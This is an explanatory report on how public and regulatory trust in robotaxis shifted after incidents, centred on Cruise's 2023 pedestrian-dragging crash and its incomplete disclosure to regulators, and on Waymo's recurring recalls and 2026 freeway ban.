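# How public and regulatory trust in robotaxis changed after high-profile incidents

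## What robotaxis are, who permits them, and what trust means

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself within a defined area and set of conditions, with no human driver on board. Passengers order one through a phone app, as they would an Uber. The largest service in the United States belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026), an industry overview on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Over the past decade, a fairly small number of failures, one fatal and others merely embarrassing, have shaped what people think of these cars and what governments allow them to do.

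### How the service works

An operator builds its driving system for particular conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, and keeps its cars within them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), list area, road type, speed, weather and time of day among these conditions. A car may therefore be fit for city streets but not for freeways. Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, but until November 2026 it offered freeway rides in only five, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

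Inside the domain, software does all of the driving. It takes in data from cameras and, in most fleets, radar and laser sensors, identifies other road users, plans a path, and steers and brakes. When the software can't handle a scene, such as a lorry unloading across both lanes, the car contacts remote assistance staff, who advise it from a distance, usually without steering it. An assistant might look through the car's cameras and suggest a way round the lorry, which the car then follows. California distinguishes these assistants from remote drivers, who brake, steer and accelerate in real time. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that both need a driving licence but that a foreign one counts, so the staff may work outside the United States.

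If something breaks, or the car leaves the conditions it can handle, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. One example is a stop at the kerb. A car that cannot reach the kerb may stop in a live traffic lane, where its passenger may be safe but the car could block an ambulance. California now uses the term "vehicle immobilisation" for a stop in an active lane that ends only when somebody retrieves the car or drives it away. Companies did not have to report such stops before the rules of April 2026, and the DMV learned of them from social media and the news, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

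The cars in a fleet run largely the same software, so a company can change how all of them behave by sending out a new version, without anyone taking them to a garage. A software fault can also affect the whole fleet. In October 2021 a test car belonging to the Chinese-American company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a street sign in California. Small rounding errors had led a diagnostic check to treat a harmless discrepancy as a sign that the car had lost track of its position. The driving system switched itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, and the resulting recall covered all three cars that ran the faulty version. Because a robotaxi's mistake is evidence about every car with the same software, while a taxi driver's carelessness reveals little about other drivers, there is reason for trust to change more after one robotaxi crash than after an ordinary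 one.

### The operators in late 2026

Waymo had 4,488 cars in its fleet in November 2026, according to recall figures reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Tesla, the electric car maker, is building up a fleet of its purpose-built Cybercab. Huxiu reported that Texas records showed 319 Cybercabs by 8 October, including 150 that Tesla registered that day. Amazon's Zoox was expanding its testing in September, according to *Battle for the Backseat* (Song, 2026).

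The main Chinese services are Pony.ai, WeRide and Apollo Go, which is run by the search company Baidu. Huxiu reported that China had more than 4,000 robotaxis, each in use less of the time than Waymo's cars. Abroad, Apollo Go has entered London in partnership with Uber, and WeRide is close to breaking even in the Middle East.

Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that dominates the earlier history, has closed. It lost its California driverless permits after a crash in October 2023 and never got them back, and General Motors stopped funding the service in late 2024.

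### Who decides what

California matters more than any other state because so much of the driving and so many of the disputes have taken place there. Two state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. Under rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, no company may deploy driverless cars on public roads without a DMV permit. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies for commercial deployment. For ordinary cars, each testing phase requires 50,000 miles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk.

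A separate agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), grants permission to carry paying passengers. It authorised Waymo to collect fares for driverless rides within the driving area that the DMV had approved. The 2026 rules leave the CPUC's requirements unchanged, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington.

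The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not license robotaxi services. According to the California DMV, it writes vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify their own compliance or apply for an exemption. Most of NHTSA's influence over robotaxis comes after something has gone wrong. Its Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and the agency can investigate defects and press for recalls. A separate federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates some crashes and makes recommendations but cannot order companies to take vehicles off the road.

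Other states set their own rules, and New York, for example, still requires a safety driver. Cities often have limited say. When San Francisco's transport authority objected to Waymo's expansion in January 2023, citing emergency calls about stalled and erratic cars, it could only ask the CPUC to refuse. California has since given local officials somewhat more power. Emergency services can declare an area closed to robotaxis, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a car breaks a traffic law, although the California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that it carries no specified penalty.

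China divides regulation differently between national ministries and cities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology controls which vehicles may enter trials and the market, the Ministry of Public Security oversees traffic, and the Ministry of Transport sets rules for passenger services. City governments choose the roads and issue local permits. They can also halt a service directly, as Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, did after a robotaxi hit two people in December 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu records the episode.

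### Suspensions, restrictions, pauses and recalls

News reports tend to run several measures together, and they differ a good deal in what they reveal about a regulator's confidence.

A permit suspension removes the company's permission to operate. Until April 2026, suspension and revocation were the only formal penalties the DMV had, and the California Assembly Transportation Committee counted only two cases, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise cars caused a series of disruptions in August 2023, the DMV could not order anything milder than suspension, so it negotiated with Cruise, which voluntarily agreed to halve its fleet.

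A partial restriction leaves a company's permit in place but limits how the company can use it. The DMV can now limit the number of cars, the area, the hours, the type of road or the weather, or require a person on board. On 11 November 2026 it used this power to bar Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", which the DMV's rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the agency waits for an investigation to finish. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the order stands until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

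Waymo also voluntarily paused its passenger service on freeways in other states, where the DMV has no authority. A company can begin and end such a pause as it likes. Waymo described it as a chance to "evaluate our performance", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). A pause may reflect caution or an attempt to get ahead of an order, and the pause alone does not show which.

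A software recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a safety defect exists, usually with a software update as the remedy. Robotaxis typically stay in service during a recall rather than going back to the factory. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026. One concerned how its cars respond to police directing traffic, and Waymo had already finished that update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no finished remedy for that defect, so it kept the cars off freeways.

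A recall query is an NHTSA inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. NHTSA opened one in November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that might pass stopped school buses, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo had dated its fix to 17 November 2025, and most of the reported incidents came after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A recall is the company's own admission of a fault. A query is more useful for studying trust because it means the regulator has begun to doubt the company's repair.

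### What trust means

The standard definition of trust comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. The paper traced this willingness to beliefs about the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence at the task. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster accepts, including honesty. Benevolence is goodwill towards the truster beyond the trusted party's own profit. For a robotaxi company, benevolence would mean putting the safety of riders and pedestrians ahead of growth.

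Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, adapted these ideas to machines. Because a machine has no honesty or goodwill, they instead considered its performance, whether its way of working suits the situation, and the purpose its designers intended. Both versions are useful here because a robotaxi passenger depends on the machine and the company behind it, and may trust one but not the other.

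Lee and See also separated trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. People often have one without the other. Someone may ride in a robotaxi with misgivings because it costs less than the alternative, while someone else may trust the cars completely but live in a town that has none. Pedestrians are harder to classify because they are vulnerable to every robotaxi on their street without having been asked whether they are willing to be.

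Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is. People who trust a system too much use it where it will fail them, while people who trust it too little refuse one that would serve them well. A fall in trust after an accident is therefore not necessarily harmful, since it may correct an earlier overestimate of the cars' reliability. Calibration can also be more or less precise. Someone who trusts a robotaxi on city streets in dry weather but doubts it near roadworks is judging more precisely than someone who trusts or distrusts robotaxis in general. The DMV's freeway order is selective in the same way.

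A failure can damage trust in a party's competence or in its integrity. A competence violation suggests that the trusted party cannot do the task, as when a car drives into a closed lane. An integrity violation suggests that the trusted party is dishonest or breaks accepted rules, as when a company gives investigators a misleading account of a crash. How people classify a failure depends partly on what the company has already said. Passing a stopped school bus is a driving error, but if it happens again after the company has announced a fix, some people will see another lapse in skill and others will wonder whether the announcement was candid. Experiments suggest that the distinction affects which responses can restore trust.

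### Whose trust, and what would show a change

Riders, the general public and regulators are in different positions, and their trust need not rise or fall together. In a San Francisco survey by the University of California, Berkeley's SafeTREC centre, cited by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, 72.5% of riders trusted the cars' safety, compared with 51% of pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers. Riding may build trust, but people who already trusted the cars were also more likely to ride, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

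The most direct evidence that riders had lost trust would be customers who stop using the service after an incident, or fewer trips per available car, ideally compared with a similar city without an incident. Total ridership, which is also a measure of reliance, is a weak guide to trust because it rises whenever a company adds cars or cities.

Many members of the public have never been near a robotaxi, so usage data leave them out. Measuring changes in their trust would require surveying comparable samples with the same question before and after an event, because a single poll taken afterwards may find widespread worry that was already there. People's behaviour is also evidence, but it is hard to generalise from. The activists who disabled cars in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets plainly objected to robotaxis, but there were few of them.

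Regulators leave a public record of the permits they grant or withdraw, the conditions they attach, the data they demand, and the time they take to lift an order. Because they depend on companies for much of what they know, integrity matters greatly to them. But their actions also reflect the law and the powers they have at the time. The DMV's August 2023 agreement with Cruise looks gentler than its 2026 freeway order against Waymo, but the DMV could not have issued such an order in 2023, so the two actions should not be compared directly as measures of trust.

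### The main incidents, by date

Doubts about safety date back to the first driverless permits. When California first allowed Waymo to test without a driver, Coren (2018), in *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*, pointed to a death earlier that year, the first in this list.

- March 2018: an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.
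- October 2021: a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a street sign in California.
- August 2023: Cruise cars blocked emergency crews in San Francisco, and one collided with a fire engine.
- 2 October 2023: a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a human driver had knocked the victim into its path.
- 7 July 2024: an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian in Wuhan, who had minor injuries, according to the AI Incident Database.
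- 6 December 2025: a robotaxi run by the Chinese company Hellobike struck two people in Zhuzhou.
- December 2025: Waymo issued a recall because its cars could pass stopped school buses.
- 20 December 2025: a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in the streets.
- January 2026: a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, as Claims Journal noted.
- 31 March 2026: at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan during a system failure.
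- 18 May 2026: Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones, which led to a June recall of nearly 4,000 cars, reported by Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*.
- 5 and 6 November 2026: three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of freeway near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

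## Case report: the Cruise crash of October 2023 and what regulators were not told

Cruise was still expanding in the autumn of 2023, despite that summer's complaints about its cars. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), dated 10 August, let the company enlarge its driverless passenger service, and the director of the California DMV was due to visit Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet. The evening before the meeting, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Three weeks later the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits.

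Most of the detailed evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials, and the engineering firm Exponent examined why the car behaved as it did. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the CPUC and made them public.

### The crash and its causes

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a red light. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and fell into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. Police cited both the driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations and judged the driver "most at fault".

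Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's records. The software had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, but it did not account for a possible collision between them when planning the robotaxi's route. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, which was the last moment when braking could have avoided contact. The robotaxi began to brake only 0.25 seconds before impact, at about 19 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, though it did not calculate how much braking earlier would have reduced the force of the impact.

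The car's next actions are harder to excuse. By the time of the impact, its software was no longer tracking the woman consistently. Most of her body was hidden from the laser sensors that the collision system relied on, and only a raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane, was in view. The system therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and registered a side impact.

Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact to avoid blocking traffic. So the car braked to a halt, stood still for less than a tenth of a second, and set off again. It was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, and the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

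The car travelled about 20 feet and reached 7.7 mph. The software never recognized that a person was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the system treated as a fault. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said the next day that this was fortunate, since the cars could otherwise travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

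The robotaxi pulled over to try to reach a minimal risk condition, which would have been sensible after a minor side-swipe. But Exponent also judged that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and, unlike the robotaxi, would not have driven on without checking. The robotaxi was unlucky in the first collision, so an official who heard only about that collision would have had little reason to doubt the car.

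Exponent relied on data from Cruise and was not asked to assess the company's wider safety culture. Outsiders can check only part of Exponent's work because Cruise blacked out much of the published version. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, a legal critique published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith (2024) asked what Cruise could gain by concealing even the number of cameras on its cars.

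### What Cruise knew before the briefings

The dragging left signs on the street. A contractor at the scene that night took more than 100 photos and videos and saw blood two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. The images reached a company database by 2:23 a.m.

Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote assistance staff saw. Notes from an internal review a week after the crash record one operator describing bumps that "you could see and hear" and another saying that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people only after Cruise had laid off staff in December, and neither gave an interview.

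Cruise's senior staff were busy trying to correct the news coverage. The first stories and a fire department statement blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that proved these accounts wrong. One vice president wrote that the company was "under siege", and from then on the staff treated the crash mainly as a dispute over who had hit the woman first.

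At 12:53 a.m. Cruise published a statement about the Nissan's role. Its press team also prepared a line for reporters, that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the pedestrian. As far as Quinn Emanuel could establish, the people who drafted it did not yet know that this was misleading. They found out within hours:

- 2:14 a.m.: A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, became available on Cruise's system. No alert went out to staff.
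- 3:45 a.m.: Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in the company's incident channel that the car had driven forward another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under it at the time, and Wood replied, "I believe so". The channel had 77 members.
- 6:00 a.m.: More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting that discussed the movement.
- 6:28 a.m.: A link to the full video appeared in the incident channel.
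- 6:45 a.m.: Senior leaders, including Vogt, discussed whether to correct the press statement and decided to leave it alone.
- 9:05 a.m.: Staff met to prepare for a call with NHTSA. The deputy general counsel described the second movement as the "biggest issue candidly", and one that Cruise would need to explain.

One person who described the 6:45 meeting to Quinn Emanuel said that the leaders feared losing credibility if they edited a statement they had already agreed. But one employee told another in a message that the leaders leaned towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". The press team kept giving out the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. Cruise did not drop the line until 13 October.

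By then Forbes had published what was apparently the first public report of the dragging. Its reporter had asked Cruise about it on 5 October, the day before publication, after hearing of it from the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Cruise decided not to respond, to avoid another round of coverage.

### Five briefings in one day

Cruise planned to summarise the crash for officials, play them the full video and wait for questions. Staff called this letting the video "speak for itself". Wood played it from his home computer over an unreliable internet connection.

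| Time on 3 October | Officials | The full video | Discussion of the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's office | Played twice, with connection problems | None |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Froze and went blank | None |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | The two sides disagree | None |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by phone | Not played; the two sides disagree on whether Cruise offered it | None |
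| 3:30 p.m. | City transport agency, police and fire department | Played as many as six times without problems | Yes, after officials asked |

The afternoon meeting is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because Wood again played the video and Cruise again did not raise the dragging, but this time the connection worked. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved, and the officials wanted to know whether the woman had been under it at the time. Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise staff present had never seen the full video either, and one described seeing the car move again as a "jolt of lightning".

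So a viewer who could see the whole video was likely to notice what had happened, though fire department officials may have watched more closely than most because the department had freed the woman from under the car. This lends some support to Cruise's claim that it expected officials to learn what happened from the video. It also means that Cruise had no good reason to assume officials understood when the picture had frozen.

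The frozen screen was not the only problem on the NHTSA call. On one occasion, according to at least two people present, Wood paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Cruise's staff had prepared an answer about why the car moved after stopping, but no one gave it, and they later marked that item "[Not discussed]" in their notes. Someone on the call said that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath, though Cruise's staff disagree about whether Wood or a regulator said it first. The remark probably referred to the rescue, but weeks later some staff worried that NHTSA could have left the call believing that the car had never moved. Cruise sent the agency the full video at 1:40 p.m.

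Around midday, engineers showed the crisis team and then the senior leaders a chart of the second movement. They asked whether to ground the fleet until Cruise had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer said no, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. Nobody followed up with the regulators from that morning to make sure they had understood. The leaders disbanded the crisis team by the evening, less than a day after the crash.

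### Two accounts of the DMV meeting

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage the agency saw ended at the car's first stop and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. The DMV learned of the movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage, and received it on 13 October.

Most of the Cruise staff at the meeting remembered it differently. They told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the full video, though it froze, and several believed the officials saw all of it at least once. Some suggested officials had looked away in shock after the first impact. But one Cruise participant agreed with the DMV. The meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. A search of Wood's computer confirmed he had the full video at the time but could not show which version he had played.

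Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had shown the DMV the full video, with a significant chance that connection problems had hidden the dragging. When Cruise showed the DMV a longer, six-camera compilation on 13 October, an official reportedly objected that this was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. The objection appears to help Cruise's case, but it does not settle how much of the crash the DMV saw, because the shorter clips also had nine camera views, according to Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the report.

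The two accounts agree on the most important point, that nobody from Cruise told the DMV the car had dragged a woman 20 feet. Wood and a vice president recalled Wood mentioning a "minimal risk condition", but the meeting notes do not record it, and Quinn Emanuel doubted that the phrase alone would have alerted anyone to a person trapped under the car. The firm considered the argument over which video Cruise played "really beside the point".

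Relations worsened over the next two weeks. On 10 October, the DMV asked for complete footage by the next day. Cruise waited until the 13th and presented the compilation, which left out footage from the lower front cameras that showed the impact and the pull-over most clearly. The DMV insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day. On 16 October, officials accused the company of misleading them. A Highway Patrol official said Cruise had an "affirmative duty" to tell them things they had not asked about.

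A Cruise vice president spoke by phone for half an hour with a Highway Patrol official that evening and reported that the officials felt "punked". She told her colleagues that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate" and that their trust was fragile. She believed the call had repaired the relationship, but the suspension came eight days later.

### What Cruise put in writing

NHTSA's crash-reporting order required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise assigned the first report, due within a day, to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. According to Luu, the people who approved the paralegal's draft included the deputy general counsel who had called the dragging the biggest issue that morning. The reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", and nobody discussed adding the car's second movement.

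The ten-day report said there were no updates. The paralegal had asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the pedestrian. One replied "unfortunately no", meaning he had heard nothing about her medical condition, but the paralegal took this as an answer to both questions. He was allowed to file without a lawyer's review if he thought nothing had changed, so he filed the report without one.

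Cruise described the car's movement after the collision to NHTSA in writing only in its 30-day report in early November, after General Motors had pressed it to. Some employees had argued that the order covered only the collision itself. Quinn Emanuel found that argument hard to reconcile with the order's plain wording. In its written answer to the CPUC on 19 October, Cruise said that the car had pulled out of its lane but did not mention that it had dragged someone, although Cruise enclosed the full video.

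### Why the lawyers blamed Cruise but did not find intent

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound". Cruise had the facts before it met any regulator and could have conveyed them in one spoken sentence at any of the briefings. The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Nobody was in charge of the briefings as a whole. Cruise's chief legal officer said he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging, and the engineer with the bad connection was left to handle the disclosure.

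Yet the firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It found it implausible that Cruise would send the full video to NHTSA while hiding it from the DMV on the same day. Cruise had also shown the video to the city agencies, and staff had prepared to answer questions about the movement. Before the NHTSA call, staff chose the full version so that no one could accuse them of "hiding the ball". A Cruise employee said he had offered to play the video on the CPUC call, and internal comments from 10 October supported his account, but the CPUC analyst on the call swore that he had not.

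Other messages suggest otherwise. Just after the DMV meeting, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in" to the second movement. She called this a concern, but others seem to have been pleased. People told Quinn Emanuel that a participant had spoken of being lucky that the DMV didn't ask, and of having "dodged a bullet". The firm replied that relief after a meeting does not prove there was a plan before it. That is fair, but by that afternoon several people at Cruise knew or suspected that regulators had missed the most serious fact about the crash. Neither the firm's argument nor a poor internet connection explains why they still said nothing.

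The finding also covers only regulators. Smith argued that Cruise had plainly misled the public, and that this became intentional at some point because its leaders knew the truth and decided not to correct the statement. The evidence for that is much stronger, since Quinn Emanuel documented the decision. Luu, who read the same material from a software industry perspective, thought such conduct was normal in that industry and probably more open than at most large technology companies. If so, Cruise's staff may have brought software industry habits into an industry where companies have legal duties to disclose.

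The report has clear limits. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise paid for it, according to Welch's *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. For the DMV's side of the disputed meeting, they therefore had only its written order and Cruise's recollections of what DMV officials had said. Smith pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. San Francisco's transport agency asked for an independent investigation, but the CPUC declined and relied on the Quinn Emanuel report, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

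These limits matter less where the report is unfavourable to the client who paid for it, so the timeline and the embarrassing messages are probably reliable. The finding on intent favours the client and deserves more caution, particularly given what Cruise admitted ten months later.

In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the one-day report, whose omissions Quinn Emanuel had attributed to misunderstanding and inadequate supervision. The admission does not prove that the oral briefings were deceptive, and prosecutors acknowledged that technical difficulties had stopped the video. Cruise also made the admission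 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which allows prosecutors to take the company to court if it breaks the terms within three years. Still, Quinn Emanuel's January 2024 finding can no longer be treated as conclusive on intent.

### Suspension, recall and penalties

The California DMV indefinitely suspended two Cruise permits on 24 October 2023, one for commercial driverless service and one for driverless testing. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The order on the commercial permit gave two grounds, that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV thus alleged both a competence violation and an integrity violation. To get the permits back, Cruise had to explain what caused the crash, what it had changed, and why it had not shared complete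 footage at the start.

Cruise then paused driverless service in every city where it operated, and on 2 November it filed a recall covering 950 driving systems. It told NHTSA that its new software would have kept the car stationary in the 2 October crash.

The company also replaced many of its leaders. Vogt left, as did the chief product officer and the head of communications. Cruise said nine others left in December, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. On 14 December, the company cut 24% of its workforce.

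Cruise later faced three financial penalties, all for what it had reported or failed to report. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) opened the commission's case by ordering Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions for incomplete information and misleading public comments. One of those comments was a blog post, published on the day of the suspension, in which Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. Cruise first offered to pay $75,000, then settled in June 2024 for the maximum of $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) broke this down as $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information.

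Cruise next agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. It had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four to describe fully what the automated system had done, which suggests that its incomplete reporting was not limited to the October crash. The Justice Department agreement added a $500,000 fine, a compliance programme and annual reports to prosecutors. In agreeing to those terms, the U.S. Attorney's Office gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and parting with the employees it held responsible.

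The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist. Losing permission to operate in its home city did Cruise far more damage than either sum, neither of which would have threatened a company of its size.

### The return with human drivers

Cruise resumed operations in 2024 with people behind the wheel. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reported renewed testing in Arizona, and CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* described tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas under closer NHTSA oversight.

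Supervised driving was a reasonable way to rebuild a safety record, but it could not sustain a business. A robotaxi with a paid driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, because the company also pays for the automation. Supervised miles could help Cruise only if they led back to driverless service. Cruise lacked the permits for that in California, while Waymo was still carrying passengers.

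On 10 December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and use the technology in personal cars instead. In the announcement, it cited the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition among robotaxi companies, but did not blame the crash. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

### How much the disclosure explains

The suspension and the closure need separate explanations, since 14 months passed between them and different people made the decisions.

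One rival explanation for the suspension is that regulators were already losing patience. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported the order alongside growing public opposition and a handful of recent Cruise crashes. Fire crews had complained of blocked vehicles, and in August the DMV had persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. The city had also asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before allowing robotaxis to expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

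These complaints probably made the DMV less forgiving, but they do not explain the timing of its order. The agency was willing to discuss a larger fleet with Cruise on the morning after the crash. According to a Cruise employee, a DMV official said as late as 16 October that the department wanted to close out the incident before moving on to the company's expansion plan. Much of the city's opposition was also to robotaxis in general, but the DMV's order applied only to Cruise.

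The crash itself is a stronger rival explanation for the regulators' actions. A car that drives off with a person underneath is alarming even if its owner reports it promptly, and the DMV listed the cars' safety as a separate ground for suspension. NHTSA's response shows that a regulator could act on the driving alone. It had the full video within hours and still opened an investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. The investigation covered four incidents, and an official told Cruise that many at the agency were worried because the car "didn't stay stopped". Full disclosure on 3 October would not have prevented that investigation and might not have prevented a suspension in California, where the DMV still had no milder penalty.

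Cruise's incomplete disclosure seems to have changed how the DMV regarded everything else the company told it. On 23 October a political consultant passed on word from the governor's office that the DMV was furious because it did not believe it had seen the full video. This account is third-hand, but it fits the accusations of 16 October and the DMV's written finding that Cruise's omission had made it harder for the agency to judge whether the cars were safe. A regulator that depends on a company's own data cannot easily accept that company's assurance that it has fixed a fault. The permits stayed suspended even though Cruise had a software remedy within weeks.

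The evidence therefore supports the view that the crash gave the DMV a reason to act, and that Cruise's failure to give a full account made an immediate and open-ended suspension much more likely. This is a narrower claim than Quinn Emanuel's, which was that the suspension was the "direct result" of Cruise's handling of its regulators. The law firm never asked the DMV what it would have done if Cruise had given a full account on the first day.

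The closure had more to do with money. General Motors was funding an expensive service that needed far more investment before it could turn a profit, and it might have given up even if Cruise had kept its permits. But the suspension made that investment less attractive, because it stopped Cruise's driverless service while the costs continued and a competitor gained a lead. No document shows how much each factor contributed. General Motors' internal discussions might, but Quinn Emanuel left them out.

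## Case report: Waymo's repeated faults, recalls and the 2026 freeway ban

Cruise lost its permits after one crash and an incomplete account of it. Waymo's problems with regulators built up more slowly, through faults that rarely hurt anyone but recurred after the company announced fixes. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five software recalls with NHTSA.

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | State of the fix |
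|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Car moves off while a school bus is still showing its stop signals | Installed 5–17 November 2025; NHTSA is now examining whether it worked |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Car slows but does not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Temporary limits by 20 April 2026; no permanent fix at the time of filing |
| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Car enters freeway construction zones at speed | Installed 16–29 June 2026 |
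| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Car enters a closed freeway lane and keeps driving | None by 30 November; Waymo keeps its cars off freeways |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Car does not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | Installed by 6 November 2026 |

The vehicle counts for Waymo's recalls are easy to confuse. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported that the flood recall covered 3,791 cars. June's freeway recall covered 3,871. The Machine Record lists a press report that gave June's figure for the November recalls, but the November documents give 4,488, according to Rivers.

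### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had failed to do so in Atlanta. The car stopped at first, but then steered right around the front of the bus, turned left, and drove away along the full length of the bus's left side. It passed close to children who were getting off.

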